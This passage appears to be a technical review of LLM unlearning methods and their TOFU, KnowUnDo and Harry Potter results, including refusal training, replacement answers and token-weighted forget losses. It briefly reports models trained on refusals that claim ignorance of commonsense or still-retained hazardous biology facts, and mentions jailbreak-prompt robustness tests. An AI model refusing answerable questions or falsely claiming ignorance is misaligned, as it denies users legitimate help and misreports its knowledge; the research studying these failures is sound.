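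The simplest replacement is a refusal such as "I don't know". Refusals are fluent, but the model can also learn to refuse questions it should still answer. Zhang and colleagues saw models trained on refusals, or with DPO, claim ignorance when asked commonsense questions. In tests by Zare Zade and colleagues on the 5% split, both kinds of training reduced utility to zero even with a retain loss. Their utility score is a harmonic mean, so one component near zero is enough to bring the whole score down to zero. A more careful refusal method, IDK+AP, kept utility at 75.2, close to the original model's 75.9.

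A model can also claim ignorance of facts it still retains. Gu and colleagues found that a model trained with IDK+AP often refused open questions about hazardous biology but still chose many correct answers in a multiple-choice test. Models trained this way could also answer inconsistently when asked again. Gu and colleagues argue that a model should refuse only if it has forgotten the answer, and should then refuse consistently.

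They also object to invented substitutes, which they consider more misleading than a response of "I don't know". This conflicts with the usual goal of matching a retrained model, because a retrained model may well invent a name when asked to name an author absent from its training data. A developer could reasonably prefer a refusal for real users, but TOFU forget quality would then be the wrong measure of success.

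*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally why a fixed target may not match retraining. A refusal matches only if the retrained model would also refuse, and a uniform distribution matches only if the retrained model has no preference among the answers. The paper also proves that if the retrained model gives a set of answers a probability of $\rho$, and an unlearning method suppresses that probability to at most $\alpha$, where $\alpha < \rho$, the total variation distance between the two models is at least $\rho - \alpha$. For example, a retrained model might guess that an author writes historical fiction 30% of the time. An unlearned model that gives this answer at most 5% of the time differs from it by at least 25 percentage points, however fluent its other answers are.

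### Combining gradient ascent with normal answers

Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, keep the gradient ascent but pair each forget answer with several harmless ones. These come from similar questions in the retain set or from GPT-4o-mini. A smoothing rate $r$ sets the balance. If a coefficient of +1 stands for ordinary training and −1 for gradient ascent, then with $K - 1$ normal answers the coefficients are

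$$\text{forget answer: } -\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{K}\,r\right), \qquad \text{each normal answer: } -\frac{r}{K}$$

The model learns the normal answers only if $r$ is negative. With three normal answers and $r = -2$, the forget answer has a coefficient of −2.5 and each normal answer has +0.5. The coefficients always add up to −1, so the weight on ascent always exceeds the weight on learning, and the push on the forget answer doesn't fade.

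This may be why the method reduces collapse without reliably preventing it. Pang and colleagues unlearned a Harry Potter book and measured perplexity on Wikitext, a set of human-written articles. Since the models didn't write this text, repetitive output couldn't lower their perplexity. Gradient ascent raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 9.0 to 47.3, whereas the smoothed version with $r = -0.4$ raised it only to 11.5. For OPT-2.7B, gradient ascent raised perplexity from 15.6 to about $10^{71}$. The smoothed version with $r = -2$ raised it to 671,000, which is still worse than the roughly 50,000 that uniform guessing over the vocabulary would give.

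The best smoothing rate also varied with the model and the source of the normal answers, so developers would have to tune it for each case.

### Vague answers that stay on topic

ReLearn trains the model on new question-answer pairs instead of using gradient ascent. Xu and colleagues use another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to rewrite each forget question in several ways, such as changing the phrasing, adding a context or introducing noise. DeepSeek-V3 then writes an answer that fits the question but contains neither the original secret nor any new sensitive detail. For example, it writes only that a person "can be reached through conventional electronic communication channels". A separate check sends unsafe answers back for rewriting.

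Training uses these answers both as replies to questions and as sentences to complete, and mixes in an equal amount of general question-and-answer data. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on all this data, plus a retain loss and a KL term. Each term has a lower bound, so nothing rewards the model for driving a probability ever closer to zero.

On KnowUnDo, ReLearn made the model forget 88% of the targeted answers and retain 74% of the others, compared with 99% and 45% for NPO with a retain loss. Answers after ReLearn were also almost as fluent as the original model's. Under a jailbreak prompt, which is designed to get around a model's restrictions, forgetting rates fell by 5.0% for gradient ascent and 9.1% for NPO but rose by 6.9% for ReLearn. ReLearn therefore seems to do more than teach the model to deflect one wording of a question.

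Generating the synthetic answers takes extra computation. For KnowUnDo, Xu and colleagues used about 1.15 million input tokens and 310,000 output tokens, and writing the data and training the model took about four hours. This is far less computation than retraining a large model, but every new removal request requires generating more data and training again. The developer must also give the private information to the model that writes the replacements, and that model may belong to another company.

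Cong and colleagues criticise ReLearn's answers as wordy, generic filler, with phrases such as "the individual in question". Three human raters gave its answers to TOFU retain questions only 1.97 out of 3 for relevance. However, Cong and colleagues trained a competing method, and their results for ReLearn are much worse than the original ones. They report a retention rate of 0.82 on TOFU and a word-overlap score of 0.47 on retain answers, while the ReLearn paper reports 0.98 for both. The criticism is fair for forget questions, which ReLearn is meant to answer vaguely, but it is less clear that ReLearn makes other answers vague.

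JensUn steers the model towards a target with a different measure of distance. Yüce and colleagues describe it as replacing both the forget loss and the retain loss with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The divergence is never more than $\log 2$ (about 0.69), so a single badly predicted token can't dominate the loss. Yüce and colleagues consider JensUn a strong and stable baseline, but it was the method that made a Llama model's general replies highly repetitive in their tests. Limiting the loss on each token evidently doesn't limit the total damage from many updates to shared weights.

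### Copying a model with blurred attention

Attention smoothing needs no new text because it replaces the forget answer with probabilities from a modified copy of the original model. Zare Zade and colleagues modify the copy by dividing its attention scores by a temperature $\tau$ greater than 1 before the softmax. If a position gives three earlier tokens scores of 4, 2 and 0, its attention weights are normally 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. With $\tau = 2$, they become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Spreading attention this way makes the copy worse at picking out the exact words needed to recall a fact, but it can still predict most of the grammar.

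The copy's weights stay fixed and it acts as a teacher. At each position in a forget answer, a KL loss trains the model to match the teacher's probabilities $q_k$, using the same kind of update as the KL retain term:

$$z_k \leftarrow z_k - \eta\,(p_k - q_k)$$

Each token thus has its own stopping point. If the teacher gives "is" a probability of 0.95 and "Hina" a probability of 0.02, training barely changes the model's probability for "is" but removes most of its probability for "Hina". The loss covers the whole answer but can leave structural tokens mostly unchanged without needing labels. This advantage depends on how well the teacher separates grammar from facts. If the temperature is too low, the teacher still gives the secret a high probability, and if it is too high, the teacher's output becomes incoherent, so Zare Zade and colleagues choose a temperature for each task.

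On the 10% split of TOFU, attention smoothing with a retain loss scored 78.7 for forgetting and 73.8 for utility, both out of 100. NPO with the same retain loss scored 73.0 and 56.6. The forgetting score includes token entropy, which penalises repetitive answers so that a model can't score high just by producing "the the the", and GradDiff scored only 0.01 on it.

### Removing only the sensitive facts from the answer

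Decouple to Forget keeps more of the original answer than ReLearn does. Cong and colleagues first have a language model break each answer into individual facts. A verifier, which can be another language model, then identifies the smallest set of facts whose removal would hide the secret. The language model writes a new answer from the remaining facts, keeping the original structure and style where possible. DPO then trains the model being unlearned to prefer the new answer to the old one, with a retain loss and a KL term on retain data.

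When asked how Elvin Mammadov has contributed to fiction, the resulting model kept his name and the original sentence structure but replaced the sensitive details with "a broad range of cultural insights". This phrase is also filler, but ReLearn's answer contained more. On the 10% split of TOFU, the method had a forgetting rate of 0.89 and a retention rate of 0.92, compared with 0.92 and 0.82 for ReLearn.

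The method needs two calls to an external language model for each forget example, and verifier errors can weaken it. When Cong and colleagues randomly reversed 20% of the verifier's decisions, the forgetting rate fell to 0.80, but retention hardly changed.

Even with a written replacement, removing the KL term lowered fluency on forget questions from 4.93 to 2.23 out of 5, although fluency on retain questions stayed at about 4.7. A KL term on retain data can therefore help keep forget answers fluent too, at least when the forget loss also favours a readable alternative.

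Masks make the DPO loss non-uniform by concentrating it on the sensitive spans and their replacements. When Cong and colleagues removed the masks, the forgetting rate fell from 0.89 to 0.72, so even with a good replacement answer, it was still necessary to know which tokens carried the secret.

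## Losses applied to chosen tokens only

A developer who knows which tokens carry the secret can give each answer token its own weight in the forget loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{w}(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Gradient ascent is the case where every $w_i$ is 1. Each weight multiplies the push on that token's logit, so a token with a weight of 0 receives no direct push.

For the answer "The author's name is Hina Ameen.", the gradient-ascent loss was −12.5 for both the retrained model and the evenly damaged one. With the ideal weights (1 for the two name tokens and 0 for the rest), the losses were −11.5 and −3.1 respectively. Minimising the weighted loss therefore favours the retrained model, which forgets the name and keeps the grammar.

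Real methods have to estimate the weights. The table shows the weights that some of the methods described below would assign in this example. The importance weights are 1 minus each token's original probability, scaled to average 1.

| Token | Uniform | Ideal | Noun mask | Two helper models, with window | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| author | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
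| 's | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| name | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| is | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Hina | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.18 |
| Ameen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.45 |
| . | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |

The model's predictions for a token can still change when its loss weight is 0, because updates for the chosen tokens change parameters also used to predict the other tokens. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* restricted NPO to the unwanted words, but the prediction loss on the general words in the same answers still rose, and model utility still fell by 74%. Adding ordinary training on the general words kept that loss low and slowed the decline in utility. Several later methods instead use a KL term to keep predictions for the unchosen tokens close to the original model's.

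### Labels from a language model or a parser

The method in that paper, Targeted Information Forgetting, labels each word in an answer as general or unwanted in one of two ways. The first is to ask ChatGPT-4 which words carry unwanted information. The second uses DistilBERT, a small model trained to fill in missing words. Each word in the answer is hidden in turn, and DistilBERT predicts it from the question and the rest of the answer. Words it predicts correctly are labeled general, and the others unwanted.

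DistilBERT should easily restore "is" in the running example but not "Hina". It can also restore a name that the question already contains, which is the right result. But the test measures how predictable a word is, not whether it is sensitive. In "predominantly wrote in the genre of", DistilBERT might predict "mainly", and the harmless word "predominantly" would then count as unwanted. It could also correctly predict a common occupation such as "doctor", which would then count as harmless even if it were sensitive.

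The same paper also changes the loss so that it lowers each chosen token's logit relative to its value in the original model, with a gradient that shrinks as the logit falls. Unlike gradient ascent, a loss on the chosen token's logit alone does not directly raise the other logits, so the other tokens' probabilities would keep the same ratios to one another if the logits could move independently.

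A parser is a cheaper source of labels. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* tests two masks built with spaCy, a standard language-processing library. One selects all nouns and the other selects named entities, such as people and places, regardless of what the question asks. For example, one TOFU question asks which genre the Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim mostly wrote in, and the answer is that she "predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired". Only "Love Inspired" is new information, but the masks also select words already in the question, such as "author" and the author's name. Training then discourages the model from repeating a name that the user supplied, which it needs to do in almost any answer about a person.

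Wu and Zhou's method, TokenUnlearn, uses the question when scoring each answer token. It hides the nouns in the question and measures how much the token's log-probability changes. A large change suggests that the token depends on who or what the question is about. The score gives this change a weight of 0.7 and the model's uncertainty a weight of 0.3. The method then either trains only on the top-scoring tokens or gives every token a weight that grows with its score.

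However, this test may not fix the problem of repeated names. If the question names Aysha Al-Hashim, hiding her name makes it much harder to predict in the answer, so the name should get a high score even though repeating it reveals nothing.

*OBLIVIATE* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2025) selects words from the vocabulary instead of positions in an answer. GPT-4o lists the target tokens, and the loss trains the model towards a distribution that gives them all zero probability. This avoids labelling each sentence, but the loss suppresses harmless uses of a word as well as revealing ones. The researchers acknowledge that such aggressive forgetting often produces incoherent text, and add two more losses to preserve fluency and general knowledge.

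### Comparing two helper models

By definition, a model would predict a structural token without having seen the forget set. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, test for this almost directly. Their method, Selective Unlearning, trains one helper model on all the data and another on the retain set only. It selects a token if the two helpers' probabilities for it differ by more than a threshold $\gamma$:

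$$w_i = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \left| p_{\text{full}}(y_i \mid y_{<i}) - p_{\text{retain}}(y_i \mid y_{<i}) \right| > \gamma, \;\text{ otherwise } 0$$

If the helpers behave like the original and retrained models in the running example, the gap is about 0.97 for both name tokens, 0.39 for "The", 0.19 for "name" and at most 0.09 for the rest. A threshold of 0.5 selects only the name tokens. A threshold of 0.3 also selects "The", because a model that has not seen this answer might begin it differently. Wan and colleagues choose the threshold by trying several values.

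They then extend the loss to a window of five tokens around each selected token, because early experiments suggested that this helps remove the whole phrase. In the example, the window adds "name", "is" and the full stop, so three of the five tokens in the loss are structural. The algorithm as printed seems to drop unselected tokens that come after a selected one. If so, the window would mainly add the two tokens before each selected token. Either way, short connectives next to a name, such as "is" and "in", become targets again.

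The helpers can be language models or n-gram models, which predict a token from counts of short token sequences. Wan and colleagues used sequences of three tokens for TOFU and five for news articles. The n-gram version needs only about 20 megabytes of memory per model and gave better overall results. The language-model version makes sense only if the helper is much smaller than the model being unlearned. A helper trained only on the retain set is already a retrained model, or close to one, and unlearning is meant to avoid retraining.

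### Confidence and entropy

Other methods use only the predictions of the model being unlearned. Importance weighting sets $w_i = 1 - p_i$, on the assumption that the model is less certain of informative tokens than of grammar. SatImp combines this with the fading weight from weighted gradient ascent (WGA):

$$w_i = p_i^{\alpha}\,(1 - p_i)$$

The first factor removes weight from tokens the model has already forgotten, and the second removes weight from tokens that are nearly certain. With $\alpha = 5$, the weight is largest at a probability of 5/6, or about 0.83. (*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* reports this peak but prints the second factor as $1 - p_i^{\alpha}$, which would put the peak at 0.87.)

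In the running example, SatImp's weight is 0.026 for "Hina" and 0.0095 for "is". The push also contains a factor of $1 - p_i$, so the first push on "Hina" is about eight times as large as the first push on "is", whereas under gradient ascent it is three times as large.

SatImp fails when the model is certain of a secret or unsure about grammar. In the Harry Potter measurements, the model initially gave "Snape" a probability of 0.9975 and "'s" a probability of 0.81. SatImp would give "Snape" a weight of only 0.0025 and "'s" a weight of 0.066, which is almost the maximum.

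Entropy depends on the probabilities of all the tokens the model could predict, not only the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.90 at two positions. At the first, the remaining 0.10 belongs to a single alternative, such as "a" where the correct token is "the". At the second, it is spread evenly over 1,000 possible names. Confidence-based weights are the same at both positions, but the entropy is 0.33 at the first and 1.02 at the second (using natural logarithms).

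Entropy-guided Token Weighting (ETW), the method proposed in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, makes each weight proportional to the entropy $H_i$ at that position:

$$w_i = \frac{n\, H_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} H_j}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, so the average weight is always 1. ETW shifts weight from some tokens to others without changing the total. In the genre example, ETW was the only method tested that singled out "Love Inspired". In another answer, about an author whose parents were a waiter or waitress and an optometrist, it emphasised "Wait" and "Opt", the first tokens of the two occupations.

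Words that aren't secret can have high entropy, such as "predominantly", which many adverbs could replace. A thoroughly memorised fact can have low entropy, so Wu and Zhou use entropy only to supplement their masking test. ETW softens the probabilities with a temperature before computing the entropy, and the best temperature depends on the size of the forget set.

Because ETW recalculates entropy during training, the weight on a token can change as the model forgets it. In the earlier four-token example of gradient ascent, entropy rose from 0.60 to 1.54 bits, then fell to 0.21 as one substitute gained most of the probability. A token might therefore gain weight at first and lose it later, which would slow further forgetting. This follows from the formula, but the paper does not test it.

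### The first tokens of a secret

Zhai and colleagues apply their forget loss only to the first three tokens of each sensitive span, because the rest of a name is often easy to predict from its beginning. They find the spans with DistilBERT or GPT-4. The remaining tokens of each span have no loss, and a KL term protects the common tokens.

At the chosen positions, Zhai and colleagues' method, PALU, takes the 5,000 tokens with the highest logits in the original model and pulls those logits towards a common value. This flattens the distribution among them instead of only lowering the probability of the correct token. Restricting the method to the single most likely token made model utility collapse to about 0.0001, which Zhai and colleagues attribute to probability moving to synonyms.

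They also found that applying the loss to one token per span gave worse utility than applying it to three, and that going beyond three brought almost no further forgetting. Choosing a fixed share of each span gave less consistent results. Using the first quarter gave a TOFU forget quality of 0.14, compared with 0.71 for the three-token version, while using the first half reached 0.69 but lowered utility somewhat.

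One weakness is that a user who supplies the first three tokens may still get the rest. Flattening can also produce odd guesses, since a model with 5,000 nearly equally likely candidates might start a name with almost anything.

### Tokens that trigger the rest of the answer

Lee, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *Direct Token Optimization*, look for tokens that help the model recall what follows. They split each forget sequence into a prefix and a suffix, with the last 25% as the suffix. They then replace one prefix token at a time with a meaningless symbol and measure how much log-probability the suffix loses:

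$$\Delta_r = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{suffix}} \Big[ \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde{y}_{<t}) \Big]$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is the sequence with token $r$ replaced. In the running example, the suffix is "Ameen" and the full stop. If replacing "Hina" lowers the probability of "Ameen" from 0.98 to 0.05, that drop alone gives "Hina" a score of 3.0. Replacing "is" should matter much less. The method applies gradient ascent to the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and a KL term to the rest.

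The method can never select a token in the suffix. In one TOFU answer, an author's genre came at the end, so the method chose his name, Nikolai Abilov, and the word "celebrated", while ChatGPT picked the genre. The KL term also covers the suffix, which makes the problem worse by training the model to keep predicting the genre whenever the original words precede it.

This may explain a result on the Harry Potter data, where the researchers measured how closely the model's continuation of a passage matched the original. The score was 99.7 before unlearning, 88.4 with the KL term and 19.3 without it. On the 5% split of TOFU, however, the KL term improved both forget quality and utility. The share of targeted tokens also needs tuning. On the 1% split, targeting 10% of the tokens caused too little forgetting, and targeting 30% made utility fall quickly.

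### A scorer learned during unlearning

Yüce and colleagues let the unlearning process itself find the weights. Their method, ATWU, computes each token's weight from the model's internal activations $h_i$ at that token:

$$w_i = \sigma(v \cdot h_i)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $v$ is a learned vector shared by all tokens. $v$ starts at zero, so every token starts with a weight of one half. Training then alternates between updating the model with the token weights fixed and updating $v$ with the model fixed. Two penalties push each weight towards 0 or 1 and keep the average weight near a chosen budget.

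The scorer needs no labels because it can learn which tokens to weight from the forget loss. ATWU uses the loss $p^{\beta} \log p$, which for $\beta = 1$ is −0.01 when a token's probability is 0.99 and −0.37 when it is 0.37. With a limited budget, the scorer lowers the total loss most by giving weight to tokens the model has suppressed. Words such as "is" get less weight because the retain loss keeps them likely, so the scorer can use this retain conflict to tell which tokens to forget.

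The process could also reinforce its own mistakes, since a token with more weight is suppressed more and is then given still more weight. Yüce and colleagues found it more stable to alternate between updating the model and the scorer than to update both together. They also report weaker gains on the smallest TOFU splits, where the scorer has few examples to learn from. The developer has to guess the budget, which in TOFU would ideally be about a quarter of the tokens.

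### Rewards for individual tokens

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it generates, so there is no fixed forget answer to label. In October 2026, Xu, Qu and colleagues introduced KARU, which gives a reward of −1 for each knowledge token in an answer to a forget question, +1 for each token of a refusal and 0 for all other tokens. On retain questions, KARU reverses the signs. A named-entity recogniser supplies the list of knowledge tokens. If the model repeats a name from the question, KARU counts it as part of a refusal, which avoids the main error of the noun and entity masks.

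KARU builds on RULE, which rewards the response as a whole. The table shows both methods' fluency on general instructions, measured with RWKU's n-gram entropy score. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| Model | Fluency (n-gram entropy) |
|---|---|
| Original | 706.6 |
| RULE, PPO | 641.5 |
| KARU, PPO | 717.7 |
| RULE, GRPO | 702.0 |
| KARU, GRPO | 707.7 |

With PPO, the whole-response reward made general text noticeably more repetitive, and KARU avoided this. With GRPO, the whole-response reward did little damage. KARU also flattens predictions at knowledge tokens and trains more often on retain examples close to the forget set, but the researchers did not measure each part's effect on fluency separately.

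In the Stephen King measurements, the average KL divergence from the original model under KARU was 1.133 at knowledge tokens and 0.219 at ordinary tokens, compared with 0.770 and 0.246 under RULE. Token rewards made the change at knowledge tokens about 50% larger and the change at ordinary tokens slightly smaller. By the same rough estimate as before, ordinary tokens still accounted for about two thirds of the total change under KARU, compared with about three quarters under RULE.

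One reason may be that reinforcement learning also gives a token credit or blame for what comes after it. If the model writes "The author's name is Hina Ameen.", the two penalties add up to −2 for every token before the name, including "is".

### How well the scores find forget-specific tokens

Researchers compare these scores using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of forget-specific tokens a method selects against the share of structural tokens it selects by mistake, as the threshold changes. The area is the chance that a random forget-specific token scores higher than a random structural one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

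For example, the running answer has two name tokens and six structural tokens, which makes 12 pairs. The noun mask ranks the name token higher in eight pairs and ties in the four that involve "author" or "name", so its AUROC is 10/12, or 83%.

Yüce and colleagues ranked the tokens within each TOFU forget answer and compared the rankings with labels from the Targeted Information Forgetting study:

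| Score | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Saturation (higher for more probable tokens, as in WGA) | 33 |
| Two helper models, or a log-probability threshold | 54 to 63 |
| Importance, entropy or noun mask | 67 to 68 |
| ATWU | 75 |

Importance ranks the tokens in exactly the opposite order to saturation, so the two figures add up to about 100.

The low result for helper models is surprising, since they come closest to the definition of a structural token. Part of the reason may be that the labels cover whole names and phrases. A model without the forget data can guess the later pieces of a name, so the gap at those tokens is small. It may also choose different connecting words, which creates a gap at tokens that nobody wants to remove.

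Even 75% is far too low for reliable selection. Suppose a quarter of the tokens are forget-specific, and the scores of forget-specific tokens and other tokens follow bell curves with the same spread. Only about half of the top-scoring quarter would then be forget-specific, compared with a quarter of tokens chosen at random.

The ranking of methods also depends on the labels. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* used different labels, which mark only the core words that answer the question. With those labels, ETW beat every other method by at least 0.06. Importance scored 0.66, so ETW scored at least 0.72. In the test by Yüce and colleagues, entropy and importance were almost equal. In both cases, the researchers' own method came first.

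### How far the probabilities should fall

Choosing the right tokens still leaves open how far to suppress them. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* compared the average probability of informative tokens after unlearning with that in a retrained model. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B on the 10% split of TOFU:

| Model | Average probability of informative tokens |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.957 |
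| Retrained | 0.415 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.578 |
| Entity mask | 0.647 |
| Noun mask | 0.539 |
| SatImp | 0.499 |
| WGA | 0.422 |
| ETW | 0.415 |

Reducing the probability of these tokens to zero would go too far, because even the retrained model can predict many of them from context. The unlearned model would then rule out plausible answers because they were once the right ones. Someone could notice that the model gives the forget answers unusually low probability compared with similar unseen text, and infer that they had been in the training data.

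PALU shows signs of suppressing forget answers more than retraining does. Zhai and colleagues used a test that tries to distinguish forget answers from unseen ones by how well the model predicts them. The test scored 1.00 on the original Llama-3.1-8B, 0.36 on the retrained model and 0.14 after PALU. They acknowledge that PALU favours strong suppression over matching the retrained model, and that it may make forget answers less likely than ordinary unseen text.

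ETW also comes within about 5% of the retrained model on the other splits. But very different token probabilities can produce the same average. If half the tokens had a probability of 0.80 and half had 0.03, the average would also be 0.415. WGA came almost as close on this split without identifying informative tokens, although it was much further off on the other two.

The researchers also chose each method's settings partly by TOFU forget quality, which compares the model with a retrained one, so a developer without a retrained model could not tune ETW this way. The entropy weights set how much each token counts, but the loss is still gradient ascent, so nothing in it stops training at 0.415.

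### The costs of selection

Accurate labels, like ReLearn's replacement answers, can require sending an outside company the private text, perhaps including the address someone has asked to delete. Lee and colleagues object to ChatGPT labels for this reason and note that such services may keep what users submit. Human annotators raise the same problem and cost more. A small model such as DistilBERT, run on the developer's own computers, avoids the disclosure.

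Choosing tokens without outside help seems to lower both forget quality and utility. With Llama-3.2-3B on the 1% split of TOFU, Targeted Information Forgetting with ChatGPT labels had a forget quality of 0.55 and a utility of 0.61, compared with 0.26 and 0.42 for Direct Token Optimization, which uses no outside help. The two methods also use different losses, so the labels may explain only part of the gap.

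Labelling the targets takes much less computing time than fine-tuning two large helper models. *OBLIVIATE* reports that, for one set of 400 documents, GPT-4o took about 26 seconds to identify the targets, while the whole unlearning process took 991 seconds. A helper trained on the forget set also memorises the information the developer is trying to delete, so the developer has to delete the helper as well.

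Applying the loss only to the exact words of an answer can also leave the fact available in other words. If the forget answer calls someone's father a florist, a loss on "florist" may leave the model able to say "he sold flowers". Yüce and colleagues found a gap of this kind in FUNDIAL, which combines a noun mask with a distillation loss. FUNDIAL did almost as well as ATWU on extraction strength, which depends on the original wording. But when they asked paraphrased questions and had a language-model judge score the most revealing answers, the score fell by 84% after ATWU and by only 41% after FUNDIAL.

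## How much of the damage comes from treating all tokens alike

Selective methods often change the form of the loss as well as the token weights. SatImp, for example, combines importance weights with an unlearning push that fades, so we can't tell from its results which of the two helped. Results from Yüce and colleagues let us separate the two effects, at least for one small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the 10% split of TOFU.

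### Two losses, with and without labels

The comparison has four arms. The forget loss is either plain gradient ascent or the saturated loss from weighted gradient ascent (WGA), and it applies either to every answer token or only to those that the Targeted Information Forgetting study labelled as unwanted. Yüce and colleagues call the labels "oracle" labels because a developer would not normally have them.

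A language-model judge compared the models' answers with the correct ones. The researchers took the highest score over several paraphrases of each forget question, asked both on their own and after some retain examples, because one leak shows that the fact is still in the model. For retain questions, they took the average. The net score is the percentage drop on forget questions minus the percentage drop on retain questions, with negative values set to zero.

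| Forget loss | Tokens in the loss | Forgetting score | Loss on retain questions (%) | Net score | Repetitiveness score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (GradDiff) | all | 37.8 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 563 | 55.5 |
| Plain | oracle labels | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 | 563 | 54.5 |
| Saturated (WGA) | all | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 | 568 | 56.0 |
| Saturated | oracle labels | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 | 566 | 51.0 |

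Labels alone raise the net score by 14.7 points, and the saturated loss alone raises it by 16.7. Together they raise it by 61.4, almost twice the sum of the separate gains. The share due to uniform weighting therefore depends on the starting point, because the labels add 14.7 points with the plain loss and 44.7 with the saturated one. Averaging over both starting points attributes 29.7 points to the labels and 31.7 to the loss, but dividing the combined gain this way is only a convention.

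Combining the two changes gives an extra gain only in forgetting. The forgetting score rises by 9.6 with labels, 12.2 with the saturated loss and 52.4 with both. On retain questions, the effects roughly add up, with the drop shrinking by 5.1, 4.5 and 9.1 percentage points. So uniform weighting accounts for about 5 of the 13 points dropped, the plain loss accounts for about as much, and nearly 4 remain after both changes.

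That is the experiment's closest measure of damage from uniform weighting, and the amounts are small. The judge gave the original model only 43.0 out of 100 on retain questions, so a 13% loss is 5.6 points, and using the labels recovers about 2 of them.

Yüce and colleagues ran each final evaluation once, and their ablations suggest how much such scores can move. An earlier version of their code gave the main ATWU configuration a net score of 66.6, compared with 78.1 in the final results. A shift that large could change either separate gain considerably, though it would not remove the 30-point excess of the joint gain. The paper also lists no separate tuning for the two oracle arms, and the plain loss might have done better with a forget weight chosen for labelled tokens.

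### Imperfect weights and other uniform losses

Like the oracle labels, ATWU's learned weights helped much more with the saturated loss than with the plain loss. They scored 27.2 with the plain loss, barely above GradDiff, and 58.5 with the ordinary saturated loss, 17 points above WGA. ATWU's final version reaches 78.1 by also putting each token's weight in the exponent of the saturated loss, which weakens the unlearning update on tokens the scorer is unsure about.

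The ablations are a cleaner test of selection, because the researchers switched off the penalty that keeps the average weight near its budget and left the loss unchanged. Without the penalty, the scorer did not settle on a small set of tokens, and net scores were between 45 and 50, compared with 61 to 67 when the penalty was on.

Under the plain loss, more accurate weights did not reliably give better results. Weights from n-gram helpers had a net score of 39.7 and entropy weights 39.4, about the same as the oracle labels, although both are much worse at finding forget-specific tokens. The n-gram version forgot more than the oracle version (55.4 against 47.4) but lost twice as much on retain questions, so their net scores were similar.

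The other half of the comparison depends on which saturated loss is used. WGA is one uniform choice, but on the same task NPO scored 54.6 and JensUn scored 82.8, close to the best arm. JensUn also damaged general writing, as it did on the larger model, with a repetitiveness score of 343 (559 for the original model) and a win rate of 23.5. A high net score therefore doesn't rule out such damage.

### Why the plain loss did not collapse

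GradDiff kept 87% of the original score on retain questions here, whereas gradient ascent without a retain loss destroys a model within tens of updates. The learning rate doesn't explain the difference. Wan and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent on the same split for about 125 updates at a learning rate of 0.00002, and the truth-ratio score on retain questions fell from 0.46 to 0.10. Yüce and colleagues ran GradDiff for about as many updates at nearly the same rate, 0.000019.

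What differed was the retain loss and its weight. In the search for the best settings, GradDiff ended up with a weight of 0.80 on the retain loss and 0.12 on the forget loss. The earlier case of "is" shows why this ratio matters. If the model can't tell the forget and retain contexts apart, the word has a single probability $p$ in both. With a retain weight $\alpha$ and a forget weight $\gamma$, the net upward push on its logit is

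$$\alpha(1-p) - \gamma(1-p) = (\alpha - \gamma)(1-p)$$

With the tuned weights, the net push is $0.68\,(1-p)$, so the retain loss outweighs the forget loss at every probability. The two pushes cancel when the weights are equal, as in the original TOFU experiments. Without a retain loss, the probability keeps falling.

The saturated loss relaxes this limit. If the weight in WGA is held fixed during differentiation, the net push becomes

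$$(\alpha - \gamma\, p^{a})(1-p)$$

WGA's tuned settings were $\alpha = 0.79$, $\gamma = 1.16$ and $a = 2.14$. At those values, training lowers the probability of "is" only to about 0.84, where the two pushes balance. A model choosing its most likely token would still write "is". The plain loss with the same weights would push "is" down without limit.

This may also explain why the two changes work so much better together. A developer using the plain loss has to keep the forget weight small to protect shared wording, which also limits the pressure on names. Labels remove shared wording from the forget loss, but the push on names never fades and can still damage weights that other answers need. The saturated loss permits a stronger push but still applies it to structural tokens. Only the combination allows a strong push that is limited to names and stops once they are unlikely. However, real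 contexts overlap only partly, and nobody has tested this explanation by varying the forget weight in all four arms.

Two further choices probably helped GradDiff. The researchers clipped large gradients, which limits the effect of any single bad update. Their search also selected ordinary retain training over a KL term. Wan and colleagues likewise got better results with ordinary retain training. Adding it to gradient ascent restored the retain truth ratio to 0.39, while adding a KL term left it at 0.11.

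The same experiment suggests that the retain loss matters more than the choice of tokens. Adding the retain loss raised the score from 0.10 to 0.39, while selecting tokens with helper models raised it only to 0.44 or 0.48. On news articles, where the score measures retained knowledge, gradient ascent alone gave 0.00, retain training raised it to 0.17, and token selection raised it to about 0.20, still far below the original 0.55. The truth ratio is an imperfect guide, since GradDiff raised it on world facts from 0.55 to 0.73, well above the original model. All four arms of the two-by-two comparison include a retain loss, so they measure only the damage from uniform weighting that remains when the largest protection is in place.

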